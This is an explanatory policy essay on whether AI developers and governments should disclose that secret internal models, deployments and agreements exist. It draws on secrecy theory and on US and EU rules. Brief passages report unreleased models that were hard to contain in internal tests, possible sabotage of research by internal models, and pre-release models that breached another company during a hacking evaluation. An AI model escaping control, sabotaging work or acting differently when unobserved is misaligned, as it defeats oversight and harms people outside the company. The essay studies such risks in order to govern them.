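# Should AI developers and governments have to disclose that secret models, deployments and agreements exist?

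## What it means to disclose that a secret exists

Companies that build advanced AI models use them before they sell them. A new model may write code and run experiments inside the company for months, and some models never go on sale. In late February 2026, most employees of Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, gained the use of an unannounced model stronger than any the company then offered to customers. Anyone outside who tried that week to judge how capable AI had become had to do so without knowing about this model. The date comes from a chart in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

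Governments hold similar secrets, such as a confidential agreement with an AI company or an order that the company is not allowed to discuss. Existence disclosure means saying that a secret of a stated kind exists without saying what it contains. Anthropic would have made an existence disclosure if it had written in February only that its staff were using a model stronger than its best product. Content disclosure means revealing what the secret contains, such as a model's test results or an agreement's terms.

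### Deep and shallow secrets

The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew the underlying distinction, between shallow and deep secrets, in a 1988 book about private law. If an employee learns that her boss held a closed meeting last week about her performance, but not what anyone said there, the secret is shallow because she knows that someone is keeping something from her. If she has no idea that a meeting took place, the secret is deep. She can respond to a shallow secret by asking about it, complaining or looking for another job, but it never occurs to her to do any of this when the secret is deep.

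The legal scholar David Pozen applied the idea to governments. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) treats depth as a matter of degree and measures it by how many people know that the secret exists, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and how soon they know it. His main example is a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. As more people learn that something is being planned, leaks become more likely, and outsiders who pool their information are more likely to guess well. Telling a few Justice Department lawyers may change the outcome more than telling many extra intelligence officers would, because the lawyers' job is to enforce the law and the law forbids assassination. Timing matters because people can influence a plan only before someone carries it out. If the public hears of the plot the day after the killing, Pozen would still call it a deep secret.

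How much people know is the hardest of the four to determine. Americans in the Second World War knew that their government was using secret methods to fight, and they broadly accepted this. But they did not suspect that it was running radiation experiments on human subjects, so their general knowledge that secrets existed gave them no real notice of this one.

An internal model, meaning one that its developer has not released to the public, can be a shallower secret by one of these measures than by another. Most of Anthropic's staff could use the February model, so it was not a very deep secret by the number of people who knew. But those people all worked for the same employer and had similar reasons to keep quiet, which is also Pozen's worry about a plot known only to intelligence officers.

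The argument about secrecy is weaker in one respect when applied to companies instead of states. Pozen, who argues that deep secrets are much harder to justify than shallow ones, bases part of the citizen's claim on the fact that a government acts in the citizen's name and with the citizen's taxes. An AI company does neither. Scheppele's version does cover private parties, but the complaint against them is strongest when the person who lacks the information has a plausible entitlement to it. Much of the dispute between the two sides is about whether the public has such an entitlement against an AI developer.

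Pozen also identifies a problem for anyone drafting a disclosure rule, which is that a secret stops being deep if it is described generally enough. Hardly anybody expected the wartime government to be developing a nuclear weapon, though everybody expected it to be developing weapons of some sort. Likewise, anyone who follows AI assumes that the big developers have something unreleased, so a company that confirmed this would tell its readers almost nothing. They would learn a good deal if it said that its staff were using a model much more capable than the best product on sale, or that such a model was doing research with little supervision. The value of existence disclosure therefore depends mostly on how specific the "stated kind" in its definition has to be.

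### The steps between secrecy and publicity

Between a secret that nobody outside suspects and one that everybody can read there are several stopping places.

| Who knows | What they know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside | Nothing | Staff use a model that the company has mentioned to no one |
| A regulator or auditor | That the secret exists, and perhaps its content | The company files a confidential report |
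| The public | That something of a stated kind exists | The company says it is using a model stronger than any it sells |
| The public | How many there are | The company gives a number, or a range such as 0 to 249 government orders |
| The public | The content | The company publishes test results or an agreement's terms |

In the middle of his continuum, Pozen puts a government programme that the other branches know about but the public does not. A proposal by annawang (2026), *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, shows what that middle step could look like for AI. Before staff could use a new version of a model for anything beyond safety testing, the company would have to file a hash of it with an auditor and then wait a set number of days, perhaps 10 at first and up to 90 later. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the model's weights, the numbers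 that make up the trained model. From it, the auditor learns that a particular version exists, but not what it can do, and can later check that the company deployed that version and no other. A company can therefore disclose that a model exists, even to an overseer, and reveal its content later or never.

Real disclosures do not always follow the order of the table. The METR chart showed scores for several internal models, which is content, but labeled one of them only "Model 4".

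### Models, deployments and agreements

Three kinds of secret are at issue. The first is a model, or something a model can do. The second is an internal deployment, which is the use of a model inside the company that built it, to write code or run research. The two often occur together, but METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) shows that they carry different risks. An unused model can be stolen for as long as its weights exist, even if the company has stopped working on it. Once staff start using the model, they could also misuse it, or it could pursue goals that nobody intended and sabotage the research it is supposed to be doing. If the company has already been using the model for months, testing it just before public release is too late to catch these problems.

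Concern about internal deployment grew during the autumn of 2026. The researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning told Fortune that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, a brief for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh (2026) argued that safeguards should cover risky non-public uses of advanced models as well as public releases.

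The remaining kind of secret is an agreement or order that involves a government. There is little record of these in AI but a long one in surveillance law. Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978 to govern surveillance for intelligence purposes, and the act set up a special court to oversee it. When the government wants to wiretap a suspected spy or obtain data from a company, it applies to one of the court's eleven judges. The judge usually hears only the government's side, in private, and a company that receives an order generally may not tell the customer concerned. The statute and the court's existence are public, so outsiders have always known that they were missing something, which makes the court's work a shallow secret. But they did not know that from 2006 the court had approved the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, on a reading of the law that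 the government also kept secret. The collection remained a deep secret until Edward Snowden leaked one of the orders in 2013. The comparison with AI is limited, because a surveillance order has a target who would change his behaviour if he learned of it, and an internal model usually has no such target.

### How far internal models run ahead

Outsiders cannot test models they have no access to, so there are few estimates of the capability gap between internal and released models. The best available estimate comes from the METR chart, which plots Anthropic's released models and its internal snapshots together. *If it's not safe for the public*, a post by Brinton from November 24, 2026, calculates the daily gap from late February to late September and finds an average of about 5 points on Anthropic's capability index. The average is 5.4 after accounting for the period when Anthropic had rolled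 back Fable, one of its public models.

The index, which scores models in points, is Anthropic's version of one that the research group Epoch AI built, using the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Any single benchmark, or standard test, is useful only for a while, because weak models all fail it and later ones all pass. The method therefore fits a statistical model to many benchmarks at once, much as examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. It places each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. In statistical models of this kind, the expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability C increases relative to difficulty D. Only the difference C − D matters, so the zero point is arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixes the public scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

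Anthropic began publishing its own variant with its Mythos Preview model. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, the company released the results only as a plot, so the post uses values extracted from it. The variant covers about 300 AI models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*. Brinton's 5 points therefore can't be translated exactly, but there is a loose guide. When Epoch AI launched the public index, it observed that 5 points went with roughly a doubling of METR's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time.

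Anthropic's own trend line is a better comparison because it uses the same scale. The company's leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6 gained about 13.6 points a year. At that rate, 5 points is a little over four months of progress. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's recent pace is double that rate, which would make 5 points a little over two months of progress.

The figure deserves some caution because it describes one company, Brinton took it from a chart, and the company computes the underlying index largely from tests nobody else can run. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR itself did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models. The chart probably understates the gap because it dates each internal model from the day most employees could use it, which leaves out any earlier use by a smaller team.

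Even a gap of a few months can mislead people about the direction of events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. That view no longer fits when the internal models are included, and the estimated speed-up rises from about 1.7 times the earlier rate to about 1.9.

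The gap between internal and public models may also widen. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the leading companies to release less of their best work as progress speeds up. A public launch requires safeguards, legal review and product design, which divert effort from building the next model. Faster progress also means that a delay of the same length hides a larger difference in ability.

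On the day Brinton's post appeared, Axios published *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), which reported similar claims about OpenAI and Anthropic. It drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the companies. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models had proved difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed they could be released safely. Some people in and around the companies were discussing whether to stop releasing frontier models, the most capable ones, and keep them for internal use. Others asked whether to train new ones at all. Anthropic said in its reply that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

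Mills's sources are anonymous, and the report doesn't give the number of models or their scores. But the companies' announcements had already made part of the story public. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which showed that a model of that strength existed. The public had reached the third step in the table for at least some of these models. In this account, it did so through leaks and results the companies chose to show, not through any general duty to disclose.

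People who agree that the gap is real disagree about what to do. Some want developers and governments to have to announce publicly that a secret of a stated kind exists, while letting them keep its content secret. Others want them to tell a regulator in confidence, so that someone with the power to act knows about the secret but thieves and rivals don't. There is also a case for keeping a model's existence secret, because hiding a model gives it some protection, as METR acknowledges in a footnote. Patel thinks that disclosing a model's existence would not be enough, and that no company should use a model to build its successor until the public has had that model for at least 90 days.

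## The case for a public duty to say that a secret exists

Supporters of a public duty usually accept that governments and companies need some secrets, but they object to secrets that outsiders have had no chance to argue about. The theory behind this view concerns democratic governments, and applying it to private AI developers requires further arguments, some of them weak.

### Secrecy that citizens can debate

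The political scientists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson made the democratic case in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996). They wrote, as quoted by Pozen, that citizens "at least have the opportunity to challenge the keepers" of a shallow secret but are "entirely at the mercy of the secret-keepers" when it is deep. Thompson later described the remedy as "second order publicity about first order secrecy", according to Mokrosinska's *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018). The secret's content can stay hidden if the decision to hide it is public. For example, a town can debate whether its police should use unmarked cars without publishing the number plates.

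As premises and a conclusion, the argument is roughly this:

1. A government may use its power only in ways for which citizens can hold it to account.
2. Some policies fail if everyone knows the details, so citizens have reason to accept some secrecy.
3. Citizens can judge whether a piece of secrecy is acceptable only if they know about it and can dispute the reasons for it.
4. Therefore, a secret is legitimate only if the decision to keep it is open to public debate.

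A similar idea goes back to Kant, who wrote in 1795 that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong if the principle behind them is incompatible with publicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that this test applies to the principle and not to each act. If the police announced the date of a raid on the local mafia, they would find nobody there, but that does not make the raid unjust.

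The same reasoning creates a difficulty for existence disclosure. Suppose a legislature openly debates and adopts a rule that lets officials refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists (a "Glomar response") whenever an answer would reveal a legitimate secret. According to the encyclopedia entry, an ideal public would have no reason to reject this rule, provided that the permitted grounds for refusal are public and the procedure has checks. The public would then have debated secrecy in general without knowing about any particular secret. Gutmann and Thompson's conclusion therefore supports existence disclosure only if the debate must be more specific than the general rule.

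Pozen thinks ordinary secrets have a democratic basis because voters can approve a system for classifying documents, live for a while without knowing what it hides, and judge the results later. But he doubts that people can meaningfully agree in advance to actions they have no way of anticipating, and he compares such agreement to a vote to give up the right to vote. On this view, a public debate about whether companies may keep unreleased products confidential would not cover a model that does research with little supervision if hardly anyone in the debate had imagined one.

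### How deep secrets escape checks

Pozen also argues from consequences:

1. Most outside checks on a government begin when somebody asks a question, complains or sues.
2. Nobody can do any of this about a secret they do not suspect.
3. Officials who face no outside checks tend to decide less well and have more room for abuse.
4. Most benefits of secrecy come from hiding the content, and hiding the existence as well usually adds little.
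5. Therefore, governments should avoid deep secrets wherever they can, even if they keep many shallow ones.

The most solid claim is that checks depend on somebody suspecting a secret. The US Freedom of Information Act lets people request government records, but a request has to describe the records, and a lawsuit has to identify what it is challenging. Pozen illustrates the claim about benefits with the Supreme Court. The public knows that the justices discuss cases in private, and they still seem to deliberate well because outsiders don't hear what they say.

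Pozen suspects that deep secrets also leak more dramatically. An official who objects to a shallow secret can discuss the objection with many people without revealing the secret's content. If the secret is deep, the official may see no alternative to making it fully public. Pozen thinks this is roughly what happened with Thomas Tamm, the Justice Department lawyer who phoned The New York Times about a secret surveillance programme of the Bush administration.

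There is less evidence that deep secrecy makes decisions worse. Pozen gives theoretical reasons to expect this, such as groupthink among a few like-minded insiders, but concedes that the claim would be hard to test. Researchers can study a deep secret only after it comes out, and they can't compare it with the ones that never do.

He also allows for exceptions. Suppose the US disease control agency finds a new virus and does not yet know how severe it is or how it spreads. An announcement could cause panic, and silence may turn out to be the right choice. He objects to the agency making this choice alone. It knows more than anyone about the virus, but it has no special expertise in weighing panic against people's chance to take precautions. Similarly, an AI company that finds a dangerous ability in an unreleased model understands the model better than outsiders do, but that does not qualify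 it to decide what risks they should run without knowing.

Defenders of deep secrecy tend to answer that it is sometimes necessary, usually citing the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. In the Blog of the APA's *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026), Mokrosinska argues that if a grave enough threat can override accountability, officials can cite each new threat to lower the threshold for secrecy. British ministers could veto disclosure in "exceptional circumstances", and the UK's Information Commissioner complained that they were using the veto against most orders to release Cabinet minutes. Mokrosinska accepts that a community may later be glad its leaders kept a secret, but she thinks this excuses what they did without giving them authority to do it again.

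### Proposals for general disclosure

Pozen's main remedy is for Congress to require the executive to disclose publicly what types of activity it has undertaken, for what reasons and under what legal authority, without identifying sources or targets. He collects several such proposals from other scholars. Under one, by Heidi Kitrosser, the president would publish a notice whenever he changed or waived a published executive order. Under another, by Neal Katyal, the president would tell Congress whenever he decided that a treaty did not apply to a conflict.

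A more ambitious approach comes from Sweden, where government departments keep a register of their documents. They can refuse to hand over a document, but the register helps outsiders see what they can ask for. The AI equivalent would be a list of internal models, perhaps with a date and a rough level of capability for each. Pozen thinks a register would make secrets shallower even if only government officials could read it.

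Pozen acknowledges that these rules have limits. Legislators cannot foresee everything that will matter, notices tend to arrive after the event, and a general notice may be too vague to scrutinise. Officials can also ignore the rule, and outsiders might never find out. But those officials would be breaking the law, which makes the secret riskier to keep and gives Congress and the courts grounds to punish them if it comes out.

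In *Secret Law*, Manes (2018) defends a stricter principle for a narrower class of secrets, the rules that officials act under. After 2001, the US government relied on secret legal interpretations for surveillance, harsh interrogation and drone strikes. Manes starts from the premise that law in a democracy must be accountable to the public. People who don't know that a secret law exists cannot request it, sue over it or press their representatives about it, so even the weak checks that remain cannot work. He concludes that the existence of a law should never be secret. Dakota Rudesill and Elizabeth Goitein, who also study secret law, have reached much the same conclusion, and Rudesill suggests a public notice, or "bell ringer", each time Congress passes secret legislation.

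The record Manes describes also shows that knowing a secret law exists helps a person little at first. The first lawsuit over the legal basis for targeted killings began in 2010. It took four years and a separate lawsuit before the public could read a legal opinion on the question.

Manes's principle fits some AI secrets better than others. He argues that hiding law needs a stronger justification than hiding facts, and points out that people accept a sealed search warrant but would not accept secret rules about when the police may search. An internal model is a fact, so it is closer to the sealed warrant. A confidential agreement that sets out what a government may do with a model is much closer to secret law, so the case for disclosing its existence is stronger.

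### Why release is the wrong trigger

Proposals to apply existence disclosure to AI date back to at least October 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, published four transparency proposals in Time magazine. Under one, developers would tell the public when they first saw a major new capability in a model still under development. Under the others, developers would publish the goals they train their models to follow and their reasons for thinking the models safe, and employees who reported dangers would have legal protection.

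Some of this has since happened. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and protects whistleblowers, and some companies publish their training goals by choice. The proposal closest to existence disclosure has made the least progress. Under SB 53, companies send their assessments of the risks of internal use to a state office in confidence, and the public still has no general right to be told about a new capability before release.

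Most of what developers publish about a model comes out when they release it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues, as METR does, that this is too late. He thinks most of the risk probably comes from internal use. Rules tied to release also work badly for a model that the company never releases, and they may encourage people to think of internal use as safe. They could even give a company a reason not to release a model, since it could then avoid the paperwork. Greenblatt also objects that companies launch models in a great hurry, so staff are likely to do a poor job of anything the law adds to the launch.

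Greenblatt would prefer regular reports, for example every quarter. A company would have to include an unreleased model if it was clearly more capable than the released ones and staff had used it for longer than a set period. To reduce the burden on companies, the law could exempt models below a certain level of capability and let companies delay publication by a few months. Greenblatt considers such reports most important when internal models are far ahead of released ones, for instance by more than a year of progress at the 2025 rate. Brinton estimated the gap at Anthropic at only about four months of progress on the company's older trend, though that could still be enough for a model to count as clearly more capable.

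Greenblatt would treat tests of earlier models as evidence about later ones, and have companies keep safeguards strong enough for whatever they might train in the next several months. He does not ask companies to disclose a model before staff start using it, because he expects that this would make the rush worse and that companies would resist it. His approach works only while progress is fairly slow and steady, and he accepts that reports would have to be more frequent if progress sped up.

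The delay could mean that the public learns of a secret model too late to object. If a model became reportable after one month of use, and reports came out quarterly, the public might wait four months to hear of it, plus any extra delay that the law allowed. By then the developer may have used the model to help build its successor.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends that developers disclose an internal model's capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance as well as its existence, through a mix of high-level public statements, redacted reports and secure audits. The paper concedes that more openness could intensify the race between developers, but considers the risk minimal because regulators and other outsiders could oversee safety better. This is only partly convincing, because better oversight might make a race less dangerous, but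 a company that reads about a rival's much stronger model still has a reason to hurry.

### Why outsiders have a stake in models they cannot use

The most direct reason is that an internal model can harm people outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI said its pre-release models had caused a security breach at another AI company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation of the models' hacking abilities, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). People can be harmed this way without being the developer's customers or knowing that the model exists.

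Internal models also shape the models the public uses later. If a model writes training code or helps select training data, its flaws may carry over into its successors. Outsiders who test a successor at release would have trouble tracing a problem back to a model they didn't know existed.

Finally, an internal model gives an advantage to the few people allowed to use it. They could have better research, software and advice than anyone else, and nobody outside would know to take this into account. Pozen cites an observation by Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a US senator who studied government secrecy, that insiders use secrecy to increase their influence over outsiders. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) recommends that companies share their internal usage policies, including who has access to the most capable systems and on what conditions, with the staff who use those systems and possibly a selected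 government agency. That would help if the danger is a small group inside a company, but much less if it is a company and a government gaining power together. This is one of the better reasons for insisting that the public should know too.

### From governments to companies

People do not have a right to hear about something merely because they have a stake in it. A shop's customers have a stake in next month's prices, but the shop does not have to announce them. The democratic argument avoids this problem only for governments, and Mokrosinska defines the people's right to know as a right that individuals hold against their government. An equivalent duty for a private developer needs another basis, and there are at least three candidates.

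One argument for applying the duty to developers is that they sometimes perform public functions. If a government uses a developer's model to decide who receives benefits or to plan military operations, citizens are still owed an account of that work, even though a contractor is involved. The argument doesn't cover a model that writes code for its own developer, however capable it is, because that isn't a public function. Even where the argument applies, the duty seems to belong first to the government that signed the contract.

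Public consent is another possible basis for the duty. AI developers depend on laws that permit their work, and in a democracy those laws are supposed to reflect what voters will accept. Voters and legislators who know only about the released models may be setting rules for technology that is already several months out of date. On this view, citizens cannot govern AI sensibly without knowing roughly what exists, so the legislature may require companies to tell them, whether or not those companies represent anyone.

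Legislatures already require some disclosure from AI developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites AB 2013, a 2024 state law that requires developers to publish information about the data they use to train generative AI. The argument's weakness is that it could apply to almost any industry. Voters also make laws about medicines and cars without hearing about every prototype, so supporters have to show that AI moves faster or carries greater risks than those products.

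One defence of the right to know is that people need certain information to make their own choices, and supporters could extend this argument to information about powerful AI. But people disagree about which information they need, and Mokrosinska argues that political decisions have to settle this, as freedom of information laws do for governments. The law that creates the right also sets its limits, and if the same is true for companies, people have no definite right to hear about internal models until a legislature grants one, although they may have good reasons to ask for one.

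Scheppele's theory can be applied to developers more directly, because it already covers private parties. Pozen reports that she regards deep secrets between such parties as presumptively unjust and thinks the law should forbid them unless there are compelling reasons to allow them. But she is mainly concerned with people who deal with each other, such as the two sides of a contract. A business that signs a three-year contract for a developer's best public model, unaware that the company already uses a far better one internally, might have a complaint of this kind, but most of the public has made no deal with the developer.

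The third and probably strongest candidate is the risk that a company imposes on others. People who store explosives next to a school owe the parents something, even parents they have never done business with. US law has applied this idea to chemicals since 1986, when Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Companies must report large stocks of hazardous chemicals, and the public can request the information. A company can claim a chemical's exact identity as a trade secret, but it must then name the chemical's general class. The law thus requires private firms to do something close to disclosing that a secret exists.

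The comparison is weaker in two respects. Chemists can measure how toxic a substance is, while experts disagree about how dangerous a given AI model is and which tests would show it. Neighbours of a chemical plant can also prepare for a leak because they know where it would come from, but it is less clear what an ordinary person should do after reading that a company has a powerful model on its servers. A regulator with the power to halt an internal deployment could do more to reduce the risk, so risk alone may justify only a duty to tell the regulator.

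## The case for reporting to a regulator in confidence

A member of the public who learns that a company is running a powerful secret model can complain or write to a legislator. A regulator with the same information can ask for the test results, find experts who understand them and, if the law allows it, order the company to stop. Regulators can also receive details that no company should publish, such as how it guards the files that make up the model. People who favour confidential reports think it matters most that somebody with power and expertise knows, and that telling everyone else adds risk but not much protection.

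Other industries already work this way. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that US nuclear regulators keep inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data, and that drug companies must submit their trial plans to the Food and Drug Administration before testing begins. Regulators in both industries learn about dangers early, even if nothing reaches a customer.

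### What officials would receive

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, made an early proposal of this kind in April 2025. Companies usually publish a "system card" when they release a model, describing its abilities, tests and safeguards. Apollo's primer, *AI Behind Closed Doors*, recommends that companies write such a card before staff start using the model, and share it with cleared employees and the relevant government agencies. Apollo drew partly on the rules for dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and new pesticides, where it found that safety information is similarly shared with selected people. It also wants companies and governments to plan together for emergencies, which officials can hardly do if they don't know a model exists. The recommendations are addressed to companies, which might get government help with energy and security in return.

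*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out in more detail when a company should report. A developer would first ask whether a new internal system is riskier than anything it has released, because the system is more capable, has fewer safeguards or was trained in a way that makes its aims harder to check. If so, the developer would ask whether its last "safety case", its written argument that the internal use of its models is safe enough, still holds. If not, it would have 14 days to send the regulator a new one. Otherwise it would report every three months, in case many small changes had added up to a large one.

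A report would cover the means, motive and opportunity of both the model and a disloyal employee. Evidence of the model's means includes its scores on tests of hacking and AI research. The company could address motive by describing experiments that give the model an apparent chance to misbehave unobserved. It could address opportunity by describing what the model has permission to do and who monitors it. The company would compare the danger with that of AI systems already open to the public, and present the best arguments against its own conclusions.

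In their guide, Delaney and colleagues would put the material about disloyal employees in a confidential annex, because describing how a company screens and watches its staff could help someone evade the screening. Companies rarely publish the results of break-in tests on their own networks for the same reason. A newer worry is that a misbehaving AI model might read what its developer has published about the safeguards. But Delaney and colleagues consider the material on the model's own misbehaviour suitable for a public summary. Their guide makes a good case for keeping certain details confidential, but hardly any case for hiding that the model exists.

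The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, supports reporting on grounds of national security. Its paper *Under the Radar* describes an "undisclosed-models loophole" in two federal measures from June 2026. The first, Executive Order 14409, created a voluntary scheme under which the government can test powerful models for up to 30 days before developers give them to trusted partners. The scheme clearly covers only models that a company plans to release. It also provides for talks about models still in development, but the institute finds it unclear whether these would include testing. The second measure, a Commerce Department letter, temporarily barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The letter reportedly named only those two, so a foreign employee who could not use Mythos 5 might still have used a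 stronger successor unknown outside the company.

The institute is most persuasive about theft. It estimates that in early 2026 internal models were about two months ahead of public ones. A foreign government that stole one could gain better hacking abilities than US agencies had for defence. The institute suggests three options, all of which would inform only the government: extending the voluntary scheme to internal models, compelling the top companies to give agencies access to them, or having companies report regularly, perhaps monthly, on what their best internal models can do. The trigger would be a model, at any stage of development, that matched or beat the company's best on a classified test.

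### The rules as they stand

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the US government when they trained, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They also had to report the results of safety tests and the steps they took to protect the model's weights. These duties applied whether or not the company ever released the model. The Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was final.

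California, New York and the European Union now have rules that partly cover internal models. The two state laws require reports from "large frontier developers", companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The EU rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones.

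| Rule | What triggers the duty | Does it reach a model never released? | Who receives the report, and how often | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Yes | The Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | The company's general safety framework. The state's annual report, from 2027, covers incidents only |
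| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 1, 2027 | The same | Yes, if the company develops or runs the model at least partly in New York | An office in the Department of Financial Services, every three months or on an agreed schedule | The company's general safety framework. The state's annual report, from 2028, covers incidents and anything else the office considers relevant |
| EU AI Act, notification duty | A model meets the test for systemic risk | Disputed | The European Commission, within two weeks | A published list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secrecy |
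| EU Code of Practice, Measure 7.1 | A signatory places a model with systemic risk on the market | Only if internal use can count as placing it on the market | The EU's AI Office, at that point and after material changes | At most a summary |

### California and New York

Under California's SB 53, a company that assesses catastrophic risk from its own use of a frontier model must send the state a summary. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

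The duty therefore applies to assessments, not models. A company does not have to say how many models it uses internally, when staff began using each one, or how far ahead these models are of its public ones. An official who reads all four summaries in a year might therefore still be unable to list the company's models.

An earlier version of California's bill would have given the public more information. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis from September, lists the ways lawmakers had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They took risk assessments of internal models out of the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. They also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Lawmakers seem to have chosen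 confidentiality more as a result of bargaining than because they judged that the public had no use for the information.

SB 53 contains one rule that requires companies to disclose that secret material exists. When a company removes sensitive passages from a document that it has to publish, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. The rule does not cover the quarterly summaries because companies do not publish them, and the law also exempts them from public records requests.

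New York's law copies most of California's. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026. The amended text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, gives officials somewhat more control than California's law does. To depart from the three-month schedule, a developer needs the office's agreement, whereas in California it only has to choose a reasonable schedule and tell the state. The New York office may also pass the summaries to other government bodies. California's law explicitly allows this only for incident reports and employees' reports, although Kwon and Casper read it more broadly.

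New York also makes large developers register by filing a statement of their names, addresses, main owners and contact people, which they must renew at least every two years. As Kwon and Casper point out, the state learns from this which companies to watch but not what models they have. The Department of Financial Services may be able to ask for more, since it has broad authority to make rules under the act, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

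Kwon and Casper find several ways an internal model could escape scrutiny under both laws. Each company has to publish a framework that explains how it reviews risks before it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of staff, the months of use or how much the company relies on the results. The duty to send summaries doesn't use the word, but it covers only the assessments a company has made, and the company's own framework largely determines when it makes one.

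Internal models also keep changing. A company might assess a model in January, then retrain it and give it new tools every day in February. If the company considers each change minor, officials may hear nothing before the next summary. Even then, they receive the company's description but not the test data behind it, and neither law provides an independent way to check that description.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead. Both laws forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but a company could still leave out a good deal without saying anything false, so outside checks would help. Such checks are feasible. In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a risk report, though no law required them to.

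The revenue threshold creates a further gap. The America First Policy Institute notes that the federal government has no view into Safe Superintelligence, a lab founded by the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, because the lab has never released a model. A lab without a product to sell is unlikely to reach the threshold of $500 million a year, so the state laws may not require summaries from developers that keep everything internal.

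### The European Union

The AI Act's notification duty looks like a requirement to tell a regulator that a model exists. Under Article 52, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its general-purpose model meets the test for systemic risk, or after the company learns that it will. The Act presumes that a model meets the test if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the notice could arrive before training ends. The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of these models while protecting trade secrets. If these rules applied to internal models, Europe would have something close to a Swedish-style register of them.

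It is unclear whether the EU AI Act applies to models used only inside the company that built them. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reviews the arguments. The Act covers companies that place a general-purpose model "on the market", and its definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. On a natural reading, a model that only the company's staff can use is not on any market.

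The opposing argument depends on the difference between a model and an AI system, which is a model plus the software and tools that let it do things. The Act covers a system once a company puts it into service, including for the company's own use. Under Recital 97, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act, a company's own model counts as placed on the market when it is part of such a system. Researchers can do little with a model that has no access to code, data and computers, so nearly every internal deployment involves a system. Pistillo finds this argument more persuasive than stretching the meaning of "on the market", and Kwon and Casper think it would mean the Act covers most general-purpose models in internal use.

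But Recital 97 also exempts a model from these duties if a company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that a coding assistant for its own engineers is exempt. The Commission could answer that a model that writes much of the code for the next product is essential to that product.

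Another difficulty is that the Act may apply to a system that a company runs only in the United States, if someone uses its output in the EU. Pistillo gives the example of a company that shares an internal system's research with its European staff. A developer without such staff would be more likely to fall outside the Act.

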